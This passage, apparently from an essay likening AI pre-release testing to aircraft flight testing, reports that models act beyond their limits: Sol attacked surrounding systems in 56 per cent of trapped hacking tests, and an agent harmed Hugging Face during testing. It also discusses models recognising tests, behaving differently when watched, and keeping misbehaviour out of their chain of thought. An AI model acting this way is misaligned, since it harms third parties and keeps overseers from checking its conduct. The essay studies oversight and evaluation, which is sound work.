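The researchers investigated their errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that any remaining difference had to come from the simulator. The simulator caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Flight testers distinguish a bad gauge from a bad model in much the same way. But the published procedure ends by comparing the forecast with the result. It doesn't set a limit on error above which the next release would be held back, and such a limit is what makes model correlation a safety measure.

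OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a hypothetical service with 100 million messages a day, such a fault could occur up to 500 times a day without having been forecast. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the researchers are trying to forecast, so they had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asked it to pick the real one. After improvements, it picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. However, GPT-5.4 was both the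 judge and the imitator, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

In envelope expansion, a flight-test team keeps the aircraft the same and moves to new conditions, whereas Deployment Simulation puts a new model into old conditions. Deployment Simulation is more like repeating earlier test points after fitting a new engine. That is worth doing, but people use a more capable model for new things, which the old conditions don't include. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

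### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave better in the test, whereas a wing's flutter speed does not depend on whether engineers are watching.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. Recognising a test does harm only if it affects what the model does, so the researchers looked for reasoning about oversight in the chain of thought. They found it in 62 to 76 per cent of the records from tests for misaligned behaviour and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

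One response is to build tests from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This helps in testing for everyday faults, but less for the most dangerous behaviour, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to break into another company's computers. Testers have to invent such situations, and models tend to recognise invented situations as tests.

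After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added traps to the hardest tasks of the same hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that it stays within limits much more reliably, or that it recognised the traps.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than a fall from 56 per cent to zero. The two tests measured different behaviour, so the contrast doesn't show that Astra recognised the traps. The simulation is probably the better guide to how Astra behaves in everyday work.

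METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that notices cheating would probably also notice worse behaviour. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaves much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks conventional pre-release tests cannot show whether a model has learned to do this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

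Astra had fewer flags than Sol, but it was also better at keeping things out of its chain of thought, so the lower count could mean either that it behaved better or that its problems were harder to detect. Nobody has a check for a language model as simple as the one a flight tester has when a gauge shows less vibration than predicted, which is to push on the wing and find out whether the wing is stiffer or the gauge has come loose.

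### Who grants clearance

In the Air Force reviews described earlier, the reviewers could not belong to the test team. OpenAI has internal checks, including an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it, but its own staff decided that Astra, a model it sells, was safe enough to release.

Outside evaluators have an advisory role. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and that the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

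The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had similar limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They say they studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the sightings in late May and the alert on 19 July, which matter most for judging how OpenAI responded. However, they state that, apart from the exceptions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

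METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The NTSB took more than a year to investigate the G650 crash, and could choose which dates to examine without Gulfstream's permission.

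Governments have mostly acted after a model's release or an incident. The Decoder reported in its article on Sol that the US government was blocking Mythos 5, a recently released Anthropic model. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. A government that can block a model has more power than any outside evaluator, but blocking a released model is different from examining the evidence for each new use beforehand, as the FAA is supposed to do for a change to an airliner.

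### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models gradually is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, which is similar to the reasoning behind flight-test envelope expansion. Limited use of its long-running model supports this argument, because it revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI found that training against tests based on those failures also made the model behave more safely in actual use.

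The argument depends on early failures being small and reversible. When the long-running model posted its results publicly, OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. The post did no harm because it contained a better way to train a small language model, but if it had contained a working attack on widely used software, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

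Critics also doubt that developers will keep getting useful warnings. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the people who investigated the Hugging Face incident called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This strong personal view is consistent with METR's concern that later models may hide what earlier ones did openly.

OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot" and tightened its procedures afterwards. The new rules for isolation and monitoring apply to tests and training as well as released products, so they cover the stage where the July incident happened. However, they came after the harm to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.
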